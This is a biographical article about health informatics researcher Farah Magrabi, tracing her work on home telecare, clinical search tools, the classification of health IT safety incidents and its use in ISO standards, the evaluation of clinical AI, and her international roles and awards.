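# Farah Magrabi: a career in health informatics and patient safety

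## From engineering in Auckland to health informatics in Sydney

Farah Magrabi is Professor of AI and Patient Safety at the Australian Institute of Health Innovation (AIHI), a research institute of Macquarie University in Sydney. Her field is health informatics, the study and design of how health care uses information and computer systems. Much of it concerns health IT, the software and hardware used in care, such as electronic records, prescribing systems and image viewers. But the field is wider than computing. *The Centre for Health Informatics at the University of New South Wales* (Coiera, Magrabi and colleagues, 2007) points out that in some health services up to 90% of information exchanges involve no stored electronic data and are often face-to-face conversations between clinicians. It describes an applied discipline in which researchers find out what users need, build something to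 meet that need, and then test it amid the interruptions of real work, because a design that succeeds with one user in a laboratory may fail on a ward.

Magrabi earned a first-class honours degree in electrical and electronics engineering from the University of Auckland in 1997 and a PhD in biomedical engineering from the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney in 2003. Both dates come from the Centre of Research Excellence in Digital Health's profile page, *Professor Farah Magrabi*. From 1999 to 2002 she also worked as a casual tutor at the UNSW Learning Centre.

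The best early record of her is a staff entry in the Centre for Health Informatics' *Annual Report 2002* (2003), under the misspelt name "Farah Magbrabi". According to the entry, she joined the staff in May 2002 "following completion of her PhD", but submitted her thesis in December of that year. The December date is consistent with her 2003 degree. The entry describes the thesis as proposing a framework for designing home telecare, and the one in the Centre's *Annual Report 2003* (2004) adds that it concerned patients' monitoring of their own health. Neither entry gives the thesis title or names a supervisor. She did the research in the Biomedical Systems Laboratory, which the electrical engineer Branko Celler ran, and wrote her papers of those years with Celler and the biomedical engineer Nigel Lovell. Either could have supervised her, but co-authorship doesn't prove that either did.

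### Monitoring patients at home

Home telecare means managing a long-term illness by taking measurements in the patient's home and sending them to a doctor. The UNSW group expected closer monitoring to bring tighter control of the disease. Magrabi, Lovell and Celler started with a single signal, the electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Their first system, published in 1999, ran entirely through a web browser. The patient recorded the ECG with a device attached to a home computer, and the browser also gave access to the stored records.

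The drawback was that the patient needed a network connection to make a recording or look at an old one, although nobody needed the data immediately. So the group put a copy of the database on the home computer, which exchanged updates with the central server at intervals and could use cheap off-peak lines to do so. The patient's screens still ran from the browser using ActiveX, a Microsoft technology for running programs from web pages, and the arrangement was clumsy.

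The third version was the Home Telecare System. Magrabi, Lovell and colleagues presented it in their paper *Home Telecare* at a biomedical engineering conference in Istanbul in October 2001. *Home Telecare for Chronic Disease Management*, a companion paper by Celler, Lovell and colleagues, reports that the group had first looked for an off-the-shelf product and found none.

In the new system, the doctor first chose which measurements to take and how often, from blood pressure, a single-lead ECG, lung function, weight, temperature and movement. The Home Client, a Windows program on the patient's computer, then prompted the patient when a measurement was due and collected the reading from instruments plugged into the serial port. A wireless sensor worn on the belt recorded movement and also served as an emergency button. Pressing it made the system dial a monitoring centre and open a voice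 line. The Home Client also delivered health questionnaires, educational leaflets and reminders to take medicines, and it kept a diary for noting visits by nurses and doctors.

The Home Client stored its results in a local subset of the database, so the patient could take and review measurements offline. It dialled the central server at times the doctor had set, or after an event such as a new reading, to upload new data and fetch any changes to the patient's programme. The doctor read the record on an ordinary web page, without special software.

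Magrabi and colleagues concluded that a web interface suited the doctors but not the patients. Doctors mostly read data, and a browser let them do this from whatever computer was at hand. The patient's computer had to run instruments, keep a schedule and issue reminders even when offline, which web pages of the time could not do. Patients might also never have used a computer, and a purpose-built program could give them a simpler screen than a browser could.

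Because the data was stored locally, a patient could keep seeing an old reminder after a doctor changed a prescription, until the home computer next connected to the server. Magrabi and her co-authors thought medication changes had to arrive almost immediately. They rejected letting the server call the home computer, because opening it to outside connections would put the patient's data at risk, and suggested that the user start an extra synchronisation by hand. This is a weak remedy, since a patient who doesn't know about the change has no reason to start one.

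The case for the design was based on use cases and the experience of building three versions, without a comparison of patients using each interface. Part of it also concerned the dial-up lines and browsers of 2001. Its most lasting observation is that two groups using the same record may need quite different software.

Celler's laboratory then tested the system with patients in Sydney and the regional city of Wagga Wagga, in a trial that ended in September 2002. In his summary for the Centre for Health Informatics, Celler called the system usable, acceptable, effective and reliable, and wrote that the Sydney patients objected strenuously when the team disconnected them. The summary gave no clinical results, and a start-up company was by then commercialising the product, so it is better evidence that patients liked the system than that the system improved their health. The laboratory also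 overspent on the trial, which left it with a deficit of more than $400,000.

Magrabi changed laboratories before the trial finished, but she continued to work on the subject for a time. *Designing Home Telecare* (Magrabi, Lovell and colleagues, 2005) used the monitoring of cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs, as a case study in design.

### The Centre for Health Informatics

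Both of her laboratories belonged to the Centre for Health Informatics (CHI), a joint venture of the UNSW faculties of medicine and engineering. Celler co-directed it with Enrico Coiera, a professor in the medical faculty who wrote one of the field's earliest textbooks. Celler ran the Biomedical Systems Laboratory and Coiera the Medical Informatics Laboratory. By the end of 2002 CHI had 23 full-time research staff and 8 research students, and described itself as the largest health informatics group in Australia.

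It had four research streams. Celler's laboratory worked on home telecare, and Coiera's worked on the other three: decision support, which meant getting research evidence to clinicians when they needed it; clinical communication; and evaluation, which tested whether new systems improved care.

Accounts differ on when the Centre for Health Informatics (CHI) began and who founded it. CHI said it started operating at the beginning of 2000, and according to AIMed's biographical page *Enrico Coiera*, Coiera founded it that year. Other biographies of Coiera give 1999. The two dates need not conflict, since a centre can be formally established before it opens, and CHI's *Annual Report 06* (2007) traces its funding from a 1999 baseline of $737,000. Coiera called Celler a co-founder in CHI's *Annual Report 04* (2005).

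In 2004 Celler's laboratory became a separate organisation and took its work on home telecare with it. Johanna Westbrook, the deputy director who had led the evaluation work, left with her team for the University of Sydney in 2006. Magrabi stayed with Coiera through both departures.

### Quick Clinical

In May 2002 she started her first job in Coiera's laboratory, as a research scientist on Quick Clinical, a search tool for general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors). Lovell, a link to her earlier work, held the Quick Clinical grant jointly with Coiera. There is no record of how she was hired.

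Quick Clinical addressed the difficulty doctors have in answering questions during consultations. They don't know which source to search, they phrase their queries badly, and they run out of time. With Quick Clinical, the doctor first chose the purpose of the search, such as diagnosis or treatment, and then typed keywords suited to it. The system used a set of rules to pick the sources most likely to hold an answer and to translate the query into the form each one required. Coiera and colleagues describe these rules as stored expertise about where and how to look.

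Work on the tool had begun early in 2001, before Magrabi arrived. Coiera wrote the 2005 paper on its architecture with Lovell and two of the project's software engineers, and the patent filing lists Coiera and another researcher, Victor Vickland. Magrabi contributed to the evaluations as first author of a 2004 conference paper on how useful clinicians found online evidence and a 2005 journal article on GPs' use of it during consultations.

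The national trial ran for four weeks in November 2002. The Centre for Health Informatics reported in its annual report that 193 GPs made 1,680 searches, 62% of them from consulting rooms. Diagnosis accounted for 37% of the questions and treatment for 32%. When a randomly assigned prompt asked for feedback on specific queries, GPs rated the results important or very important to the patient's care in 73% of cases. The same report elsewhere gives the number of GPs as 250 and as "over 220", and the Centre later gave it as 227. The figure of 193 is probably the one to use, because it comes with the detailed results.

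Judging by these numbers, some GPs will search for evidence while seeing patients, which many people had doubted. It is less clear how many will do so regularly. Doctors averaged 8.7 searches each, or about two a week, but the most common number was one, and one doctor made 74. All the participants already had the internet in their consulting rooms, and the trial had no comparison group. The doctors themselves provided the ratings of importance.

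A laboratory experiment from the same year compared Quick Clinical with a conventional library-style search. The centre's researchers gave eight clinical scenarios to 75 hospital doctors, GPs and senior nurses, and randomly assigned each person to one of the two systems. Both systems raised the share of correct answers by an average of 20%. Quick Clinical was faster overall. Doctors were both faster and more accurate with it than with the library-style search, but nurses were neither.

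Coiera and colleagues later credited Quick Clinical with a 20% improvement in decision accuracy and with cutting the average search from 6.6 minutes to 4.5, but in the 2002 experiment the conventional system had produced the same average gain in accuracy. They also argued that one extra minute per consultation would require the equivalent of 800 more doctors in Australia, so saving two minutes was a significant contribution. But doctors save that time only in consultations where they search, and the GPs in the national trial searched about twice a week.

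Magrabi was then second author, after Coiera, of the published protocol for a stronger test, a randomised trial in routine practice. The trial's entry in ISRCTN, a public registry of clinical trials, lists changes in prescribing among the main outcomes and gives May 2006 as the completion date. The control group received no intervention, so the trial could show whether having Quick Clinical changed what doctors did, but not whether it was better than another search engine.

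### Posts, and the partnership with Coiera

By the 2003 report, Magrabi had risen from research scientist to research fellow. Two years later she won a Dean's Postdoctoral Fellowship for research towards safer electronic prescribing systems, according to the Centre for Health Informatics' *Annual Report 05* (2006). This is the first sign in the centre's reports of the subject she would work on for the rest of her career. In 2006 the Australian Research Council, the national funder of non-medical research, awarded $240,000 to a three-year project she led on engineering safe decision support.

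By the following year she was the contact for the Centre for Health Informatics' whole safety and evaluation programme, while Coiera was the contact for clinical communication. The centre's *Annual Report 07* (2008) sets out the programme's premise that software can make care safer but can also cause new kinds of error. According to the report, standalone clinical software that relied on manual data entry was not then regulated in Australia or overseas. The centre had just begun studying critical-incident databases with the Australian Patient Safety Foundation, which was the start of the incident studies that she and Coiera later wrote.

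The 2007 report also announced a plan to combine CHI and several related groups in a new Institute of Health Innovation in 2008, with CHI keeping its own identity. CHI is now part of AIHI at Macquarie, but the date of its move across Sydney is less certain. Magrabi appears as "Dr" in a staff photograph in CHI's *Annual Report 2012*. She was an Associate Professor at Macquarie by September 2015 and a full Professor there by late 2023.

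Papers and grants show fairly well how Magrabi and Coiera have divided their work, though not who had which idea. During the Quick Clinical years, he held the funding and she did much of the evaluation. The grant for research on changing GPs' decisions through online evidence named Coiera, Westbrook and two other investigators but not Magrabi, although all four were her co-authors on the trial protocol. Their roles have since reversed on many projects. Her Macquarie University profile lists four projects that began in 2024 or 2025 with Magrabi as primary chief investigator and Coiera as a chief investigator under her. All four concern AI in health care, and the two have also co-written a national roadmap on the subject.

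## How health software harms patients: the incident studies

The first of the two positions Magrabi has argued for is that health IT harms patients in recognisable ways, which can be identified from the incident reports that health services already collect. This position grew out of a study of critical incidents that the Centre for Health Informatics began in 2007. An incident report is a record, usually written by staff or a manufacturer, of an event that harmed or could have harmed a patient. Medicine has long used such reports to prompt investigations in hospitals and to give early warning of unexpected drug reactions. In Macquarie University's *Research to improve IT systems in healthcare*, Magrabi's group describes its work as extending these methods to computer problems.

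Incident reports are well worth studying because designers can test software only for the failures they think of, while reports come from wards and surgeries where people use it when tired, interrupted or in a hurry. Even a report of a rare problem can be useful. If an update corrupts a list of drugs, every clinic that installs it faces the same hazard, so one good description may justify a fix.

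Magrabi doesn't argue that paper records were safer. *Health IT for Patient Safety and Improving the Safety of Health IT*, by Magrabi et al., describes a hospital in Joplin, Missouri, that finished moving to electronic records three weeks before a tornado wrecked its building in 2011. The paper records were lost, but six days later the staff were treating patients in a mobile unit with access to the full electronic records.

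### Building the classification

In *An analysis of computer-related patient safety incidents*, Magrabi, Ong and colleagues (2010) searched 42,616 incidents from 2003 to 2005 in a voluntary reporting database covering one Australian state. They found 123 that involved computers, and 99 remained after they removed duplicates and irrelevant reports. They read a quarter of these to find "natural categories", drawn from the reports rather than from a theory of how software fails. Two coders then independently sorted the rest, putting an incident in more than one category where necessary. The 99 incidents contained 117 problems of 32 types.

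A coder classifies each problem by whether the machine failed or the trouble arose in the interaction between the person and the computer. The coder also identifies whether the information went wrong on entry, in transfer or on output. General technical faults form a separate group.

Two examples from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Classification tool for health service organisations* (2020) show why both decisions matter. In one, a nurse doesn't retrieve the last page of a patient's discharge summary. In the other, a printed prescription doesn't match the medicines on the screen. Both are failures to get the right information out of the system. Training or a clearer screen might prevent the first, but the second needs a software repair.

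The Australian reports covered 99 incidents, enough to start a list of what goes wrong but probably too few to rank the problems. Entering information accounted for 31% of problems, transferring it for 20%, output for 20% and general technical faults for 24%. Machine faults made up 55% of problems and mainly delayed clinical work. The other 45% came from the interaction between people and computers, and mainly meant staff had to redo work. Where reports gave the consequences, 38% of incidents had a noticeable effect but harmed no one, and 34% had no noticeable effect.

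### Reports from the United States and England

The next study used a much larger source, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) database of medical device problems, called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report problems to it, and clinicians and patients can do so voluntarily. In *Using FDA reports to inform a classification for health information technology*, Magrabi, Ong and colleagues (2012) searched 899,768 MAUDE reports from January 2008 to July 2010 and found 1,100 about health IT. After they removed duplicates and unrelated reports, 678 remained. These described 436 events and 712 problems.

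The researchers used the US reports to add four categories to the original 32, covering software functionality, system configuration, network configuration and connections with devices. The reports also contained clearer evidence of harm. Patients were harmed in 46 events (11%), and the researchers linked four deaths to health IT problems. Almost half of the events were hazardous circumstances. Magrabi later returned to FDA reports to study machine-learning devices.

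Technical problems made up 96% of the problems in the American study and 55% in the Australian one. The balance between technical and human problems depends heavily on who is reporting. Manufacturers report faulty products to the FDA, but a nurse who picks the wrong item from a menu has little reason to tell a device regulator. The higher American figure therefore does not necessarily mean that American software was worse, and neither figure should be generalized to all health IT.

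The same caution applies to the small number of reports the searches found. Health IT made up 0.2% of the Australian incidents and 0.1% of the American reports, but these shares don't show how rarely it causes trouble, because they don't account for how often clinicians used the software or how many problems they never reported. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, a later analysis of FDA databases, warns that MAUDE can't be used to find out how common any type of event is, because events are under-reported. Magrabi and colleagues made a narrower claim, that MAUDE is a useful source on the nature of software problems and what they mean for safety.

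A more complete record comes from England's National Programme for IT, a government project to computerise the National Health Service (NHS), which had a dedicated team to handle safety events. In *Clinical safety of England's national programme for IT*, Magrabi, Baker and colleagues (2015) analysed all 850 events the team managed between September 2005 and November 2011. Of these, 574 were potentially hazardous circumstances, 205 had an observable effect on care, 36 were near misses, and 22 involved harm to patients, including three deaths.

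The 850 events contained 1,606 contributing problems, 92% of them mainly technical. Human problems were less common but more often linked to harm (odds ratio 3.98, 95% confidence interval 1.90 to 8.34). The interval is wide because few events were harmful. Magrabi and colleagues give the percentages behind this result as 25% and 8%. These probably mean that human problems made up 25% of the problems in harmful events and 8% in the others, since the figures are hard to read as rates of harm when only 3% of events harmed anyone.

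The English study also covered large-scale events separately, defined as those that affected at least ten people or more than one IT system. Of these 191 events, 39% affected the delivery of care, compared with 20% of smaller events. This supports the argument that software differs from most other hospital hazards because one fault can reach many patients at once.

### General practice and the wider literature

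In the TechWatch study, 87 Australian GPs reported 90 incidents over 19 months in 2012 and 2013. The researchers had asked for events that disrupted care, harmed a patient or nearly did so, so the reports illustrate the problems in a small practice but can't be used to estimate what share of all computer problems is serious. *IT problems in general practice could be putting patient safety at risk*, a Macquarie University press release on the study, gives examples such as choosing the wrong drug from a drop-down menu and, after a distraction, ordering medicine for the wrong patient. Other errors began when a practice updated its software or moved old records to a new system, and the researchers recommended watching for hazards at those times.

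Michael Kidd, a co-author, added that clinical software in Australia was "not built to any common safety standard" and that nobody systematically oversaw it in use. In 2007, the Centre for Health Informatics had pointed to a similar gap in regulation.

Kim, Coiera and Magrabi (2017), in *Problems with health information technology and their effects on care delivery*, then reviewed 34 studies. They arranged the findings along an "information value chain", which runs from a person's use of the technology to the patient's outcome. A fault may not reach the patient, for example if a pharmacist notices a wrong dose, which helps to explain why reports describe many more hazards than injuries.

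Josi Wergin, a risk analyst at the American patient safety organisation ECRI, reports in *Medical Errors and Health IT* that 53% of the studies in the review linked health IT problems to harm and death. This is a percentage of studies, so it doesn't measure how often IT problems hurt someone. Most of the evidence in the review was qualitative or came from case reports.

Other groups have found many similar reports. *The effects and preventability of 2627 patient safety incidents* (Martin, Ghafur and colleagues, 2019) draws on ten years of reports of health IT failures in England and Wales. Analysts at Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority, where Marella was programme director, examined 3,099 reports about electronic health records.

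Together, these studies are strong evidence that health IT contributes to harm and that the same problems recur in different countries. They are weaker evidence of how much harm it causes. A report is someone's account of an event, and many patients are already seriously ill, so working software would not have prevented every death linked to a computer problem.

### Sorting an incident from a heart unit

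In *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* (2026), Md Shafiqur Rahman Jabin applied the classification to an event in a heart intensive care unit on January 18, 2026. Jabin, a researcher at Linnaeus University in Sweden and the University of Bradford in England, helped develop the version used, the Health Information Technology Classification System (HIT-CS).

The unit's central monitoring system lost its connection to the server twice, at about 11 am and 1 pm. During these periods it neither displayed nor stored patients' data. No alarm sounded, and staff discovered the loss only at 4 pm, when they tried to review the recordings. A trained staff member entered the restart command, but nothing happened, and then the screen froze. The IT department restarted the main computer. The investigation confirmed no injuries, but the missing data made a full check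 impossible.

Jabin first classified the main problem as technical, because hardware or software had failed, and narrowed it to a loss of availability and connection. The failed restart was a second technical problem. Jabin then classified the effect on information as an output problem, because information was unavailable and then permanently lost, and listed the late discovery as a human contributing factor. Jabin also noted that the failure occurred during continuous monitoring and affected every patient on the system.

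The resulting record is compact, and an analyst could compare it with other server failures. The human label is doubtful, though. Staff noticed the problem late because the system gave them no warning, and Jabin found no unsafe act by frontline staff when analysing the same event with a framework for human error. A reader who saw only the label might recommend more vigilance, but the investigation's proposal, an automatic alert for a lost connection, is a better remedy.

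### From journal papers to an ISO specification

The scheme by Magrabi and colleagues reached Australian hospitals through the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, a national government agency. Hospitals were introducing electronic systems for managing medicines and had many competing ways to classify problems with them. The Commission wanted a single standard and built guidance around the scheme.

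The Commission's version differs from the 2010 original. It has 24 categories under four headings: availability and infrastructure, use of the system, problems with the system itself, and transitions such as moving records or switching to paper during a breakdown. It doesn't strictly separate human from technical problems. Use of the system, for instance, includes a hacker stealing patient records. The heart unit's lost connection would fit fairly easily under availability, but the late discovery has no obvious place. Anyone comparing results over time needs to check which version the analysts used.

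To support its choice, the Commission cites a 2017 literature review in which 10 of 18 incident investigations had used the scheme. Magrabi co-wrote that review with three others, so the count may well be right but isn't an outside assessment. The Commission's 2019 update again found the scheme widely used. According to Macquarie University, the scheme's other users include the Australian Digital Health Agency, the US Joint Commission, ECRI and the incident monitoring system of British Columbia in Canada. The American Nursing Informatics Association endorsed it in 2015. This uptake later helped Magrabi win a Research Action Award.

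Macquarie University says that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted the classification in 2018 "as the basis for" ISO/TS 20405, a technical specification for recording, analysing and reporting safety events that involve health software. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care uses the same words but dates the adoption to 2019. A biographical note from the CRE in Digital Health, a research centre whose safety stream Magrabi led, says that ISO adopted the classification into "a global practice guideline".

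The specification gives more limited credit. The introduction to ISO (2018) lists existing reporting schemes from the United States, England and Japan, then mentions growing academic research, "including the classification for problems associated with IT systems in healthcare". According to the introduction, those schemes and the research "have helped greatly in the preparation of this document". The wording closely matches the name of her group's classification, but the introduction doesn't name her, and it credits the classification as one influence among several. According to the foreword, an ISO technical committee prepared the text.

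Magrabi's influence may still be larger than the introduction suggests. Most of the clause on classifying events in ISO/TS 20405 falls under the heading "Information input/output errors", which resembles the 2010 grouping. Her work seems to have helped shape the specification, though "the basis for" is her supporters' description. The correct date for the specification is May 2018, when ISO published it (*Health informatics*, 2018). ISO confirmed it in November 2025, so it remains in force.

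### Where the categories fall short

Researchers who adopted the scheme soon wanted to adjust it. *Classification of medication incidents associated with information technology* (2013) describes a Dutch project that used a national registry of medication incidents, which had received 4,161 reports in a year. The researchers sorted the IT-related reports with "the Magrabi classification" but allowed for new terms when necessary. According to Macquarie University, the 2017 review by Magrabi's own group covered 34 studies and required no new categories. That is encouraging, but some of those studies may already have used the scheme, which would make a good fit less surprising.

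In *Classification of Electronic Health Record–Related Patient Safety Incidents* (2021), Palojoki, Saranto and colleagues in Finland found no international consensus on how to collect and analyse errors caused by technology, although ISO had published its specification three years earlier. They developed their own classification for hospitals with mature electronic records, starting from an earlier Finnish tool, and tested it on incidents from the six months after a new system went live.

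*Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden* compares the HIT-CS with the World Health Organization's general classification for patient safety. The WHO scheme has a category for medical devices but wasn't designed for health IT, which is why a specialised one was needed. However, the WHO scheme covers contributing factors and outcomes more fully than the HIT-CS does, which is a reason to use the two together or borrow from one to improve the other.

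Reports of software problems are also hard to find. *The need for a refined classification system and national incident reporting system* notes that NHS England receives around 50,000 reports a year under "medical device/equipment". In Sweden, care providers filed about 1,000 reports and manufacturers about 5,000 under a similar heading in 2020. The options on such forms are mostly physical devices, so a software problem can be lost among reports about pumps and beds. This is a serious problem for the claim that routine reports can reveal health IT hazards, because researchers can classify only the reports they find.

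In *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* (August 2026), Jabin goes further and argues that better categories won't solve the underlying problem. Any classification has to divide an event into separate, stable pieces, but health IT incidents often develop over months, through a design decision, a local setting and the shortcuts staff adopt to cope with both. Jabin's example is a doctor who enters a medication order twice because the screen and the workflow allow it. Depending on the scheme, this is classified as a medication error, a user error, a workflow problem or a design fault, and none of these labels describes how the doctor, the screen and the workflow interacted.

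Jabin identifies four things that are lost when incidents are sorted into categories: the interactions between people and technology, the way an event unfolds over time, its spread across systems, and a fair account of responsibility, since "use error" can become a routine label for mistakes that the design made likely. The point about time is the most persuasive, because categories record what failed but not how the event unfolded, and adding more of them won't change that. The point about spread is weaker, because analysts can record scale separately, as Magrabi's group did in England and Jabin did for the heart unit. The point about responsibility directly affects how Magrabi's results should be read. If some of the human problems in the English data were responses to bad design, their link with harm is a reason to redesign screens at least as much as to retrain staff. Magrabi and colleagues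 had already drawn a similar lesson in 2010, when they called for interfaces that help users notice and correct errors.

Jabin still calls classification "indispensable" for surveillance and learning, and was using the HIT-CS in 2026, so the disagreement is about how far to rely on the categories. Magrabi's group has also acknowledged the limits of incident reports. In the 2010 paper, the group called for sources of information besides incident reports. *Using automated methods to detect safety problems with health information technology*, a scoping review from the CRE in Digital Health, notes that clinicians' reports often appear well after the event.

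### Teaching software to sort the reports

Reading reports by hand is slow, and her group has tried to automate part of it. In *Using convolutional neural networks to identify patient safety incident reports*, Wang, Coiera and Magrabi (2019) trained a neural network to classify reports by 10 incident types and 4 levels of severity. The network represented words as lists of numbers, with similar values for words used in similar ways, and learned which word patterns went with each category. They used 2,860 reports to train and validate the classification by type, and 1,160 for severity. These are small datasets for a neural network, and a rare incident type may have only a handful of examples.

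Wang and Magrabi (2025) addressed this shortage in *Assessing the transferability of BERT to patient safety*, using a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learned general patterns of English from a large body of text, so in principle it needs fewer incident reports to learn a new task. Wang and Magrabi tested how well that knowledge carried over to 10 incident types when data was limited and some types were much more common than others.

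This work covers patient safety incidents in general, not just those involving computers. Its most direct use for health IT would be to search the "medical device" files, which are too large for people to read in full. But such a model is trained on reports that people have labelled, so it will tend to reproduce their judgements, including any habit of blaming users for problems caused by a badly designed screen.

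## International roles and honours

Magrabi's longest international post was with the International Medical Informatics Association (IMIA), the world body for health informatics societies. According to her Macquarie University profile, she co-chaired its Working Group on Technology Assessment and Quality Development from 2013 to the end of 2022. Andrew Georgiou, a colleague at AIHI, was her co-chair for much of that time.

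The encyclopedia article *International Medical Informatics Association* lists a separate IMIA working group called Health Informatics for Patient Safety. The group covers Magrabi's field, but her profile lists no post there.

Her own group dealt with evaluation, which means testing whether a system does what its buyers expect and finding out what else it does. Evaluation matters for safety because evaluators can look for problems before anyone is hurt. They can also compare a new system with the old one and count how many people used it, which isn't possible with incident reports.

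### The 2016 paper on unintended consequences

In *Improving Evaluation to Address the Unintended Consequences of Health Information Technology* (2016), Magrabi, Ammenwerth and colleagues set out the group's position. They argued that health IT affects patients much as other treatments do, so health services should demand similar evidence that it is safe and effective. Their concerns went beyond injury to include risky workarounds that staff may invent to avoid a bad system, and slow access to test results, which may cancel out the money a hospital saves by avoiding duplicate tests.

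They suggested several reasons why the demand for evidence had come some 60 years after the first computer applications in health. Managers, not clinicians, usually buy the software. People are so used to computers in shops and offices that they forget the ones in health care affect patients. The industry had also been setting the direction for half a century.

Unintended consequences are hard to evaluate because researchers choose in advance what to measure, and by definition nobody expected these effects. The group addressed this partly through a planning guideline and a reporting checklist, both published before Magrabi became co-chair. The guideline, GEP-HI, covers six phases of an evaluation, from the first outline to the final report, with about 60 points to consider. The checklist, STARE-HI, has 30 items, including one for describing unexpected observations, good or bad, and discussing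 their possible causes. It can improve reporting only of effects that researchers have noticed.

Magrabi and colleagues also recommended regular monitoring through indicators, figures that health services collect in the same way over time. Nordic surveys, for instance, asked doctors whether an IT system had caused or nearly caused an adverse event. Such surveys allow comparisons between countries and products, though they measure what doctors remember and believe. Magrabi and colleagues anticipated automatic monitoring from system logs, which would let someone act as soon as a figure moved off target. They acknowledged that changes in outcomes are hard to attribute to software because many other things affect patient safety.

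The group's other resources were EvalDB, a free database of more than 1,800 evaluation studies, and recommendations for a master's-level course of about 150 hours. EvalDB's volunteers recorded unintended consequences only when the abstract mentioned them, which abstracts seldom do. A researcher could find evaluations of prescribing systems, but couldn't easily find the ones that had identified a particular kind of harm.

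Magrabi and her co-authors acknowledged practical obstacles to evaluation. Money for it is often short once a system is running, so they wanted it included in the original budget. Health IT projects are political, and evaluators may face limits on what they can report. Serious effects may also be too rare to count, but they argued that researchers can describe and fix a problem without a representative sample. That is true for fixing problems, but a hospital choosing between two products still needs to know which fails more often. The paper offered no evidence that hospitals using these tools had ended up with safer systems.

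### The 2019 paper on clinical AI

In April 2019 the group and its counterpart in the European Federation for Medical Informatics (EFMI) applied the same approach to AI in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision Support*. Clinical decision support is software that advises clinicians or patients on diagnosis, tests or treatment. Researchers had mostly tested the new machine-learning tools in laboratories, and little was known about their effects on patients. The two groups saw a growing risk that political and commercial pressure would lead to tools being adopted because they seemed promising.

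They recommended evaluation at every stage: design, development, selection, use and continuing surveillance. During design, the right measure depends on what the tool is for. A triage tool must be good at separating urgent patients from the rest, while a tool that helps a patient decide whether to have an operation must give an accurate figure for that patient's risk. An accurate tool can still be unfair. If software ranks people for a donated organ by how long they are likely to live, it may rank poorer patients lower because poverty reduces life expectancy.

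A hospital choosing an AI product needs to know where the training data came from. The paper gives the example of a link between blood pressure and complications in intensive care, where machines measure pressure continuously. The same link may not hold on a ward where a nurse takes one reading a day. The groups therefore proposed labels for AI products that would state the population and setting behind the training data, the decisions the tool supports and any known problems, without revealing the developer's design. Such a label would help a hospital rule out unsuitable tools, but the hospital would still need to test a tool locally to find out whether it works there.

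The groups' main worry about tools already in use was automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on software and stop checking for themselves. The paper cited experiments by Magrabi and colleagues with a simple rule-based prescribing aid. People checked prescriptions less when they had the aid, and made more errors when it was wrong. The groups expected opaque AI to make this worse, since clinicians can't easily check reasoning they can't see. They suggested clearer explanations and training in vigilance.

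The groups also expected evaluation to become continuous, because patients and treatments change and an algorithm that suited a hospital when it was installed may not suit it later. Developers would then need to recalibrate it. The groups thought reports of suspected harm should go to a trusted third party.

Parts of the paper are now dated, because it was mainly about tools that read images or predict risks and came out before clinicians began using chatbots built on large language models. It also left open whether GEP-HI would suit AI. But the concern about moving a tool from one setting to another has held up well. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, a later critical appraisal, reports that many decision support systems lose accuracy in real use because patients, workflows and data collection differ. Research has also moved in the direction the groups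 wanted. *AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a recent focus on putting these tools into practice and on how clinicians interact with them.

### The group's other work and its awards

The working group produced further position papers during Magrabi's term. *The Safe and Effective Use of Shared Data Underpinned by Stakeholder Engagement* (Georgiou, Magrabi and colleagues, 2018) dealt with health data that several organisations use. *Managing Pandemic Responses with Health Informatics* (Magrabi, Ammenwerth and colleagues, 2021) dealt with the difficulty of assessing digital tools during the pandemic. The work has continued without her as co-chair. The European group's page, EFMI's *EVAL*, lists regular joint meetings in 2025 and 2026 and a 2025 paper on evaluation for safe health AI. Magrabi did not co-write that paper.

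IMIA named the group a Working Group of the Year for 2014 and 2015, and Magrabi and Georgiou received the awards as co-chairs. Each ceremony took place a year later, so Macquarie University's news items call them the 2015 and 2016 awards. Macquarie's *AIHI staff win 2015 IMIA’s Working Group of the Year Award* (2015) places the first ceremony at a congress in São Paulo on 20 August 2015. The university's prize record, *IMIA Working Group of the Year Award 2014*, gives Rio de Janeiro in September, which is probably a mistake. According to Macquarie's *AIHI staff win 2016 IMIA Working Group of the Year* (2016), the award for 2015 was the group's third, which put it on IMIA's "Honor Roll".

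The award recognises a group's achievements and team effort in support of IMIA's mission, so it is mainly an honour for service. Rutgers University's *Casimir Kulikowski* reports that IMIA's history group, like Magrabi's group, has won the award, for both 2014 and 2015.

### MedInfo, editing and international AI groups

In 2023 Magrabi co-chaired MedInfo, IMIA's world congress, which met in Sydney from 8 to 12 July. The host, the Australasian Institute of Digital Health, lists her co-chair as Martin Seneviratne, a clinician scientist at Google Health. A separate editorial chair, Jen Bichel-Findlay, wrote the preface to the proceedings, *MEDINFO 2023*. The congress received 935 submissions, which 279 reviewers read, and accepted 228 full papers. According to BESydney's *MedInfo 23* (2023), more than 2,387 delegates from over 50 countries attended.

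Magrabi has been an associate editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* (JAMIA) since 2020. The journal published both her study of FDA reports and her 2017 review with Kim and Coiera. Associate editors usually choose a paper's reviewers and advise on whether to publish it.

She also joined the Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health in 2020. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology, ran the group with the World Health Organization. Her profile gives no end date for her membership, but the Global Initiative on AI for Health replaced the group in 2023, so this is best treated as a past role.

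Magrabi appears to hold two other appointments, though neither has a published start date. OECD's *Farah Magrabi* lists her in the Expert Group on Health of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares and advises on public policy. Macquarie University describes her as one of Australia's representatives on the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that now works within the OECD. The two bodies share a website and some of their work, so these may be the same appointment. Neither institution says what she has contributed. Both roles are separate from her advisory posts with Australian agencies.

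### Fellowships and prizes

In September 2015 Magrabi won one of the first four Research Action Awards from the Sax Institute, a Sydney non-profit that promotes the use of research in health policy. The award was for her studies of IT-related harm and the classification that came out of them. A panel of Australian and international experts chose the winners.

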